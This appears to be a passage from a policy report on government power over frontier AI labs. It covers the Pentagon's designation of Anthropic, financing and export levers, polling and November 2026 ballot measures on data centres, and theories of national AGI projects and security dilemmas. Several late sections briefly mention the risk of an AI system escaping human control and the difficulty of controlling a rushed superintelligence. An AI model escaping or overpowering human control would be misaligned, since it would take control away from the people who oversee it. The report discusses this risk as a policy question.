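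| Designation under the 2010 law | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Upheld 2–1; rehearing requested |

#### The position now

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The wider measures remain blocked, though Axios reported in August that the government was expected to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.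 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The government still wants Anthropic's products. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and White House officials then discussed working with Anthropic on it. According to press reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. A lab has some leverage even over a government that calls it a security risk if agencies can't easily get a similar model elsewhere.

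### Contracts with the other labs

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon also awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google and xAI. These sums are small compared with the cost of frontier compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, $200 million would pay for a site with 1 GW of IT power for less than nine days.

Losing a military contract is much less serious than losing the customers who follow the government in dropping a company. Before Lin suspended the measures, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government answered that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction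 was protecting Anthropic at the time.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a memo to staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". The episode showed Hegseth's bargaining position, as he had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

### OpenAI and the "backstop"

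On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity and perhaps government would help finance its data centres. She described the government's part as a "backstop", or guarantee, that would make the borrowing possible. Lenders would charge less with a federal guarantee because taxpayers would cover their losses if the borrower could not pay.

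Critics took Friar's remark as a request for a bailout. Within hours, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would replace any frontier lab that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, but acknowledged that it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories.

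In a letter on 27 October, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, server makers and grid equipment. It had also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. The letter contained no request for taxpayers to guarantee OpenAI's own debts, so it was consistent with Altman's denial. But the tax credit would have cut the cost of the company's data centres, and guarantees for its suppliers would have helped it indirectly.

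Officials seem to have ruled out rescuing a failing lab, but not providing cheap finance for AI infrastructure. Trump's July 2025 order on data-centre construction had already provided for loans and loan guarantees to qualifying projects. Less than two weeks after Sacks's statement, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's power.

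A loan guarantee would give the government leverage before signing, when officials could attach conditions, and again if the project ran into trouble and the borrower needed their agreement to change the terms. It would also mean that a strict safety rule could cost taxpayers money if it hurt the borrower's revenue.

### Shares, licences and land

Intel is the clearest example of the US government turning aid into ownership. In August 2025, Intel was still waiting for $5.7 billion in grants that Congress had funded for chip makers. On 7 August, Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business links with China. Two weeks later, after Tan had met Trump, Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares in exchange for that money and $3.2 billion from a military chip programme. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors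 on most matters. It has little formal control, but Tan has reason to listen to it because it is one of Intel's largest shareholders and the president has publicly called for his resignation.

The government is not known to own shares in any frontier lab. Labs have not depended on federal grants the way Intel did, so officials would have to offer something else in exchange for a stake.

Export licences are one source of US government power over AI companies. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. That August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales in return for licences. This power affects labs mainly when they build abroad. OpenAI's planned campus in Abu Dhabi needs American chips, and Washington did not approve large shipments to the Emirates until months after the campus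 was announced in May 2025.

A federal land lease could give the government more control over a lab's work. In January 2025, President Biden ordered officials to seek agreements letting government testers evaluate the models that companies developed or ran on federal sites. Trump later revoked the order. A future administration could similarly make military access a condition of a lease. These leases are too new to show whether an agency would refuse to renew one for a tenant that had fallen out with the White House.

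The labs can withhold more from the government when testing is voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models. In return, they benefit from the government's classified expertise. Either side can stop cooperating.

| Form of dependence | What the government can withhold | Has it done so? |
|---|---|---|
| Military contracts | Its own business, and some of its contractors' | Yes, from Anthropic |
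| Loans and guarantees | Cheaper finance | It publicly ruled out a bailout; no lab is known to have applied and failed |
| Shares | Aid, until the company gives up part of itself | Intel received its remaining grants in exchange for shares; no known case with a lab |
| Export licences | Chips for sites abroad | Yes, from Nvidia; approvals for the Emirates were slow |
| Federal land | A lease, its renewal or room to expand | No known case |
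| Testing agreements | Classified expertise | No known case |

### Democratic control and political punishment

Supporters of closer ties argue that elected officials should control military technology because voters can remove them, while nobody outside Anthropic can remove Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses. The D.C. majority similarly wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

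This argument is convincing for the contract itself. If existing law allows too much surveillance, Congress should change it, and a company's terms of service are a poor substitute because the company can change them at any time. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could go elsewhere. There is also a practical reason to do more than cancel one contract, because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military.

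The need to control military operations is a much weaker argument for the rest of what the government did. The government could have kept that control without barring a housing regulator from using Claude or stopping contractors from buying it for unrelated work. At a hearing, Lin asked a government lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not give a yes or no answer. Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm representing 149 former judges who supported Anthropic, argued that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception.

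Companies may also gain influence over the officials who are supposed to control them. The US government owns part of Intel, so it profits when Intel does well, and a department that relies on one lab's model will be reluctant to see that lab restricted. The Pentagon helped AT&T resist a break-up in the 1950s for similar reasons. An administration can punish one company while favouring another, so evidence of pressure on Anthropic doesn't show that other labs are independent of the government or that they aren't gaining influence over it.

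Congress could distinguish legitimate control from punishment more clearly. It could let the Pentagon reject any supplier for its own systems, but require evidence of covert interference before officials restrict that supplier's business with anyone else. It could also bar officials from tying loans, licences or leases to a company's public statements.

### The agreements nobody hears about

Most of this evidence exists because Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and went to court, and a lab that accepts them leaves no comparable record. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" wording in every new AI contract, so other suppliers have probably accepted some version of it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether those companies agreed with the policy, negotiated private safeguards or decided that resisting would do them too much harm.

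In the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but neither company filed one in its own name. The companies may have disagreed with Anthropic, been content to let trade associations speak for them, or wanted to avoid antagonizing the government, which is a customer.

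Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon. If so, fewer public disputes would be poor evidence that labs and officials were getting along. Publishing the usage terms in unclassified AI contracts would let outsiders see which limits a lab had given up, even if it never complained.

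## What polls, experiments and elections show about public consent

Most Americans oppose an AI data centre near their home, and on 3 November 2026 local voters chose restriction in nearly every ballot contest about data centres. Pollsters have rarely asked whether people would accept a government overruling a local refusal.

### A data centre nearby

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a national survey from 2–18 March 2026. Gallup asked whether people would favour or oppose "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Some 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and only 7% were strongly in favour. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. Opposition to data centres hardly varied with income, education or whether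 people lived in a city.

Other pollsters found different levels of opposition. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) puts local opposition at 61% among 1,320 adult citizens in June and July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Gallup's survey was also in March, so the 22-point gap between the two must come mostly from method. One likely cause is that Gallup offered no neutral option. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) did offer one, and found 65% opposed among more than 3,200 adults in June. Distance matters too. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) asked about a data centre within three miles and found 50% opposed in October. After the election, the result in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* fell between these levels.

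So opposition could be anywhere from half to three-quarters, depending on what "oppose" and "local" mean. The trend is clearer because Annenberg and POLITICO both repeated their questions. POLITICO's figure was only 28% in January.

In a larger survey, *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 8,512 adults in January whether data centres were "mostly good or bad" for several things. For the environment, 39% said mostly bad and 4% said mostly good. For home energy costs, the figures were 38% and 6%. More adults said data centres were good for local jobs than bad (25% against 15%), and the same was true of tax revenue. About a quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centres. Those who had heard a lot were more negative than those who had heard a little. On home energy costs, 67% of the first group said mostly bad, against 42% of the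 second. Learning about data centres may turn people against them, or people who already dislike them may read more about them.

### The country, the state and the town

People are more willing to accept data centres farther from home. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. They split 40% to 40% on building data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

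Pollsters disagree about whether the country as a whole still wants more data centers. In March 2025, Change Research found 65% in support and 14% opposed. The firm's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found about 36% in support and 53% opposed in April 2026. But in July, America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, found that support for building them in the United States was nine points ahead of opposition. A government that built over local objections could have claimed national majority support in 2025, but would have trouble doing so now.

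Support for American leadership in AI doesn't easily translate into support for data centres. In May, the Rainey Center (2026), a policy group whose memo advises developers on winning support, asked 1,010 registered voters to rank seven priorities for data-centre policy. Protecting local land, water and natural resources came top. "Ensuring the U.S. beats China in the AI race" came last, with 10% putting it first and 36% putting it at the bottom. People may well want America to lead in AI but care more about their local resources.

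### Who should decide

Poll respondents mostly favour local control when asked who should decide, though their answers depend on what the decision is. Styf's *Voters want local governments to have most say on data center projects* reports an August survey of 2,533 registered voters. Half wanted local governments to have the most power over whether a data centre goes ahead, while 21% chose the states, 11% the federal government and 7% the companies. In the Rainey Center's poll, 48% wanted the community to decide by public vote, and 9% wanted the federal government to have the main say.

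More people favor federal control when asked about rules than when asked about a particular site. In Napolitan News Service's *25% Want Feds Deciding Regulations on Data Centers* (2026), which asked about "regulations and licensing", 25% chose the federal government, 37% the states and 30% local governments. In June, Rasmussen Reports asked 1,129 likely voters to choose between national legislation and leaving the issue to states and localities (*Questions*, 2026), and found that most did not want Congress involved.

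None of these questions describes an override, in which federal officials approve a campus they consider necessary for defence after a county has refused it. No national poll is known to have included such a question. The nearest is another question from the August survey, reported by The Center Square. In response, 68% said communities should be able to limit data centres that strain local electricity, water, land or infrastructure, while 22% said communities should accept the strain for the sake of growth and the country's technological future. The question names the local harms and leaves out defence, so it probably understates how many people would accept an override on security grounds. A question that described a military need and no local harm would overstate it.

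### Does a security argument change minds?

No published experiment appears to have measured how a security argument affects public support for a data centre. To do so, a researcher would show the argument to a randomly chosen group, show nothing to the others, and compare the two groups' support for the same project.

The Rainey Center ran a weaker test. It read respondents eight arguments for data centres and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. The argument that China would otherwise win the "AI arms race" scored a net +30 points. Assurances about water and power scored +37, and jobs and taxes also scored higher than the China argument. All eight scored well, including the claim that data centres make it cheap to stream television, at +26, so the scores mostly reflect people's willingness to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. The ranking is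 more informative than the scores themselves, and the China argument ranked in the lower half.

The Center's other test found less support for the security argument. The Center told voters that companies might build data centres abroad, "including China", if the United States built too few, and then asked them to choose. Only 28% wanted to make it easier to build at home, while 48% wanted to put local concerns first even if more data centres went overseas. The gap had grown from 10 points to 20 since February. Republicans split evenly, at 39% each, so the argument seems to offset local concerns only among the voters who are already the least hostile. Everyone heard the same introduction, so the result can't show how many people it persuaded.

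Two randomised tests come closer to the subject, though neither covers security. Change Research mentioned AI to half its sample, and national support was 35% in that half and 37% in the other. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. It concluded that people judge the other facilities on their merits, but judge data centres partly by their opinion of the AI industry. Both results can be right if most people now think of AI whether or not the question mentions it. They would also suggest that a security message has to overcome distrust of the industry as well as worries about water.

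In *A Public Health Frame Arouses Hopeful Emotions about Climate Change*, Myers, Nisbet and colleagues (2012) randomly gave 1,127 Americans a news article about climate change that stressed the environment, public health or national security. The security version seemed to anger some readers who were already doubtful about climate change. The experiment measured emotions about a global issue rather than support for a local project, so it shows only that a national security message can backfire.

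### Payment and fair procedure

The University of Virginia team asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said it would take more than $1 million. The researchers estimate that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which is less than 1% of the roughly $38 billion that a 1 GW campus would cost at Abilene's prices. If people did as they said, the payment would persuade half of the non-supporters and raise support to about 59% of residents.

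People may not do what they say, though. Respondents who expect to bargain have a reason to name a high price, and those who have never seen a campus may name a low one. The survey also asked only non-supporters, so it could not show whether an offer of money would put off some supporters.

Offering people money can reduce their consent. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports on 1993 interviews with 305 residents of the area around Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village under consideration for a nuclear waste repository. Asked to suppose that federal experts and parliament had chosen their community, 50.8% said they would accept the repository. The interviewers then added an offer of between $2,175 and $6,525 a year for each resident, and acceptance fell to 24.6%. The economists argued that many people had been willing to accept the repository as a civic duty, and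 that the money turned it into a deal. Some residents may also have taken a large offer as a sign of danger.

The Swiss result is the best support for the national-interest argument, since half of the residents would have accepted an unpleasant facility because the country needed it somewhere. Residents are less likely to feel the same duty to accept a commercial data centre, because its owner makes a profit and they would reasonably expect a share.

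Small losses may matter more to people than large gains. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that support for a local data centre halved if it would add $10 a month to energy bills. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) describes an October poll in which support for statewide moratoria softened when companies committed to pay the electricity costs they cause and reduce the local environmental damage. In the Rainey Center's poll, 61% wanted Congress to make the Ratepayer Protection Pledge binding, and only 15% thought a voluntary pledge was enough.

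The better evidence on consultation comes from wind farms. *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects* (Firestone et al., 2018) draws on a survey of 1,705 people living within five miles of American turbines. Residents were more likely to consider the process fair if they thought the developer had been open and the community could influence the outcome. Those who considered the process fair liked the turbines more. This is a correlation, and people who like the turbines may remember the process more favorably.

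Something similar seems to be happening with data centres. Lundry describes an OpenAI-funded national survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot.ai, in which 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves. Climate Power's *POLLING MEMO* adds that voters expect data centres to be built whatever the community thinks, an expectation that an override would confirm.

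We don't know whether a local veto would raise acceptance. The municipality that hosts Finland's Onkalo repository could have vetoed it but agreed to it. For data centres, nobody seems to have run a randomised experiment that offers a veto to some people and not others.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

Ballots are stronger evidence than polls because the votes had consequences in most places, and voters had usually heard some of the arguments. Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 and took 73% of about 260,000 votes. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counted fewer contests but found the same single exception, and noted that six earlier votes in 2026 had also favoured restriction.

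| Type of measure, in Lundry's count | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on wanting data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure | 5 | 51% |
| Financial conditions | 1 | 87% |

Several of these votes overruled an elected council. In February the council of Wilmington, Ohio, had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents forced a vote by petition and overturned all four rezonings by about 80%, although the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through by then. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to add data centres to the approved uses of land in the Eldorado Valley. A council's approval is therefore an unreliable sign of its residents' consent, which is a problem for any policy that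 treats a county board's agreement as the community's.

The weak support for procedural rules is surprising, given how many people complain of not being heard. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one exception, about 75% of 430 voters rejected an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Sprigg Township, Ohio, had to adopt zoning to get a say over a data centre at an old power plant, and only 53% voted for it. Both measures also covered other kinds of building, and some landowners who dislike data centres may dislike zoning more. Some opponents may also see a hearing as a step towards approval.

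The places that voted were not a random sample, because opponents often put the question on the ballot and towns content with their data centres had no reason to hold a vote. Still, 73% is close to the results of broader surveys. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of people across Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

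### Why a candidate's win proves less

Candidates who campaigned against data centres also did well. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points after calling the incumbent "the face of data centers". Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, adds that Democrats took control of Georgia's utility regulator for the first time since 1996.

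But Democrats did well almost everywhere. According to Bonatesta's figures, they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by 5 November, while Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber. In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, 89% said the same of the cost of living, and 56% said so of AI and data centres. Brown would have benefited from the wider swing whatever his views on data centres.

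Even the 56% is uncertain. TrueDot randomly split its sample in two. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% ended up reporting an influence. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the random split means the 24-point gap comes from the wording. Only 3% in the same survey named data centres as their most important issue.

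Party choice doesn't separate supporters from opponents either. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their community but still voted Republican. In its exit poll, 62% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats were opposed. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issue mattered, but reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. That comparison is confounded because candidates choose their advertisements partly according to how close the race is.

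The data centre issue may nevertheless have started to help Democrats. In May, voters trusted Democrats and Republicans equally on data centres, at 38% each. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage among battleground voters in an exit poll for Climate Power, which campaigns on the issue.

### Are the opponents just louder?

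Supporters of data centres often argue that hearings attract a vocal minority and that the typical resident doesn't mind, and the industry has some evidence for this. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Airedale by Modine, a maker of cooling equipment for data centres, in which 45% expected a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one. POLITICO's finding of 28% opposed in January 2026 also fits. A council that dismissed a noisy hearing as unrepresentative in 2025 may have been right.

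By late 2026, local opposition probably extended beyond the people who attend hearings. In every recent poll on local opposition, at least half of respondents were opposed, and general-election voters include many people who would never attend a hearing. Climate Power (2026) found that rural counties with a contentious local debate were far more opposed than voters overall. In cities and suburbs with such a debate, opinion was close to the national average, so local campaigns there don't seem to have created the opposition.

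The argument holds up better on how strongly people oppose data centres and what terms they would accept. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found in June that few people claimed to know a lot about data centres, so many opponents are not deeply committed. The median non-supporter in the Virginia survey named a price that a large developer could afford, while about a fifth would accept nothing below $1 million. If the people who organise and sue come mostly from that fifth, they are less willing to settle than the typical resident who opposes data centres. A developer who negotiates only with them may conclude that no deal is possible, and a government may then override a county that would have voted for a better offer.

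## Theories of how security status shifts power

Polls and votes show how residents react to a security argument, but not who gains power once officials or judges accept one. Four bodies of theory address that question, and their predictions differ because one treats a strategic site as an emergency, another as a public service, a third as a weapon and the fourth as a move in a contest between states.

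### Securitisation: naming a threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory most fully in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their theory, calling an issue a threat to the nation's survival is itself an act, by which a leader claims the right to handle the issue outside the normal rules. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the book's comparison to making a promise or naming a ship, which also change something through speech.

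McDonald (2008), in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security*, explains that the 1998 book calls the claim alone a "securitising move", which becomes securitisation only if the relevant audience consents. The government need not adopt an emergency measure, as long as the claim has won enough acceptance to justify one. Acceptance is more likely if the speaker holds high office and the threat resembles one that people remember. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about them. The theory doesn't cover whether a threat is real, so it applies to both genuine and invented dangers.

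Whether a security argument works depends partly on who has to accept it. At Stratos, the state authority's board accepted a military purpose that many residents did not, and it was the board's opinion that moved the project forward. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats meet little resistance because people have no direct experience that contradicts them, and counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a successful case. By this reasoning, a security argument should work less well for a data centre, because the neighbours can judge the noise and water use for themselves.

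McDonald objects that the theory is too narrow because it concentrates on what leaders say at one moment and neglects images, routine administration and meanings that build up over years. This is a serious problem when applying the theory to compute, because several changes in American oversight came through a contract clause, the membership rules of an advisory council or a filing category that keeps a report from the public. None of them needed a speech about survival. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the EU and China, similarly finds the theory better at explaining why AI became a security issue than how each system turns the threat into rules.

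A government may also get the outcome it wants without a security claim, as the English approvals showed. Securitisation is therefore one way around ordinary politics, and its main additional effect may be on what outsiders can later see and challenge.

### Public utilities: privileges with duties

When a railway or telephone company had infrastructure status, the state might give it powers over land or protection from competition, but in return the company had to serve everyone on fair terms. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) applies this American legal tradition to AI.

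Their argument starts from how few companies supply the industry. They divide it into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for AI chips, and three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated theirs. Such suppliers can charge rivals more or favour their own products. Antitrust cases take years and deal with one company's past conduct, so the two law professors want rules in place beforehand:

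- **Separation** would stop a cloud company from also selling models and applications. A 1906 law did something similar to railways, which could no longer carry most goods from companies they partly owned.
- **Equal access** would make a provider accept all comers and treat similar customers alike.
- **Published prices** would let customers check that they were paying the same as others. A regulator could also set the prices.
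- **Interoperability** would let customers move their work from one provider to another.

Another proposal is a public cloud that would compete with the private ones. Separation is easier to enforce than equal access, because a regulator can check what a company owns more easily than whether it treats every customer fairly.

Utility law gives customers a right to service and makes prices public. A security regime tends to do the opposite, and may put the government's orders first, exclude some customers and keep the terms secret. A company can be subject to both, as AT&T was, and AT&T's military value helped it resist a break-up.

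Narechania and Sitaraman nevertheless think their approach would improve security. An attack or a mistake at one cloud company could shut down dozens of AI applications for hours or days, and customers could not easily restart them elsewhere. A military that buys from a few suppliers is also likely to pay high prices for poor work. In a later essay, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman rejects the idea that the United States should leave its largest AI companies unregulated so that they can beat China. He argues that companies without competitors innovate less.

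A duty to serve could protect a lab that rents its compute. When Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, a cloud company with a statutory duty to serve every customer would have had a legal reason to keep Anthropic as one. But the professors also suggest equal-access rules for models, which would restrict the labs. A lab could probably still ban a use for everyone, though it would be harder to turn away a particular customer.

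The utility model could also change the terms on which data-centre developers acquire land. Interstate gas pipeline companies have the power of eminent domain but must accept rate regulation. A data-centre developer that wanted a similar power could reasonably face similar duties.

Critics reply that AI changes too quickly for this kind of regulation. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the products change quickly but the structure of the industry does not, and that waiting gives companies time to become powerful enough to block any rules. They were too confident about the structure, since frontier labs now also get computing from Oracle and SpaceXAI. But the labs still depend on a handful of firms, which is enough to support most of the argument. The history of AT&T suggests a more serious problem with regulation, that it can end up protecting a monopoly from competitors.

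### The prediction of a government project

In "The Project", chapter IV of the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Aschenbrenner expects it to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, and thinks a lead of months could decide a war.

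From this he infers that the US government will not leave the work to start-ups. He argues that private labs would need the intelligence agencies to provide vetting, surveillance and guarded sites to keep Chinese spies from stealing their models. He also trusts the government's chain of command more than a company's. In his view, courts, laws and military norms have restrained American governments for two centuries, while the labs' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". Finally, he doubts that competing companies would delay a training run if safety tests gave questionable results.

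Aschenbrenner imagines the government working with the labs through contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or through a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies that the labs would join more or less "voluntarily". He does not expect the army to take over the labs. Such a gradual process is often called "soft nationalisation", in which shareholders keep the company while officials gain control through contracts, finance and security rules. The change would be hard to date because no single contract would mark it, whereas the telephone takeover of 1918 had a definite date.

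#### How the forecast is doing

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the essay against events up to May 2026. Many of its forecasts about computing and electricity were correct or on course, but most of its political forecasts were not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the president had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Washington had loosened its controls on chip exports, although Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten them. However, military contracts with the labs had grown.

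The deadline has not passed, and President Trump has since set up the Super Intelligence Force. But the government also tried to cut off Anthropic, which would be unusual if it were preparing for a merger. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI (Fortune, 2025), so he has a financial interest in how people see its future. That is a reason to check his forecasts, as Dubach did, but not to dismiss them.

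*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the prediction, arguing that AI may resemble industrial capacity more than a nuclear weapon. The output of a data centre, like electricity, becomes militarily useful only in combination with other equipment and people, whereas a finished bomb is already a weapon. A government can have a strong army while buying its electricity rather than owning the power stations, and it might be content to buy AI in the same way.

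Government control would not make the sites secure immediately. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for deeper state involvement, warns that a national project built with today's supply chains could end up with hidden Chinese sabotage devices in its data centres. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years.

### One project or several

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising AGI development in a single project would probably do more harm than good, though it warns against confidence in either direction.

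A single project would presumably reduce racing between Western companies. The gain might be modest, because regulators could restrain several companies too, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than each other. The effect on racing with China is less clear. Putting all the West's chips into one project could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to stop and test. But China might centralise its own work in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had justified the project as a race with China would also find it politically harder to pause.

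A single AI project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be a more attractive target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew big enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups, than to stop China.

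The main worry is that concentrating AI development in one project would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Without competitors, few outsiders would have the expertise to notice abuse or a commercial reason to expose it, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also be closer to the White House than any one of several companies could be, since those companies would have to share access to one president. Lawmakers could give the project an independent board or make it share its models, but a later government could reverse those rules more easily than it could abolish a competitor.

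This reverses Aschenbrenner's chain-of-command argument. He fears a company chief executive with the power to overthrow the government, while Forethought fears a government, or a faction inside it, that no outside company could resist. Both dangers are plausible if AI becomes as powerful as they expect. Aschenbrenner recognises part of the second danger, noting that even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project and suggesting that the Senate should confirm the new project's leaders.

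Another argument for a single project is that each additional lab adds a chance that someone will build a system that escapes human control. This argument's weight depends on how likely such an escape is. The Forethought researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and readers with a higher estimate could reasonably prefer one project. The researchers also admit that protecting several labs well enough may be impossible.

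They do not think centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. The government could stop the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell older models to its rivals, such as those trained with a tenth of the computing effort. It could also limit a central body to basic training and safety testing, and leave private companies to adapt and sell the models. In January 2026 Forethought published work on another option, a project run jointly by several governments.

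### Rivalry: provoking the danger

The case for a national project assumes that rivals will not respond in ways that leave everyone worse off. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes this danger, which international-relations scholars call a security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, others cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack, and their precautions leave everyone less safe. Protecting a data centre against sabotage could look to the Chinese government much like preparing a rush to superintelligence.

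In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Better secrecy would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies could still steal the results, the United States would gain no lead, and if they could not, China would have a stronger reason to attack.

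A state that got past this danger would face two more. It would have to control a hastily developed system strong enough to defeat the world's armies. Even if it succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other citizens as over foreign enemies, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

#### The choice as a game

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma". In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back therefore does best by holding back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would do better to race whatever the rival did.

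If the rival holds back with probability *p*, these scores make holding back worth 10*p* on average and racing worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%, so it requires very little trust that the rival will do the same.

But the numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If that outcome scored −100 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 93% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Someone who thinks that losing the race means permanent subjection to China can accept the model and still want to race.

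#### "They will build it anyway"

This is the usual reply to the rivalry argument, and Katzke and Futerman give an example in which it works. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, with results they consider equally bad. They will then go ahead.

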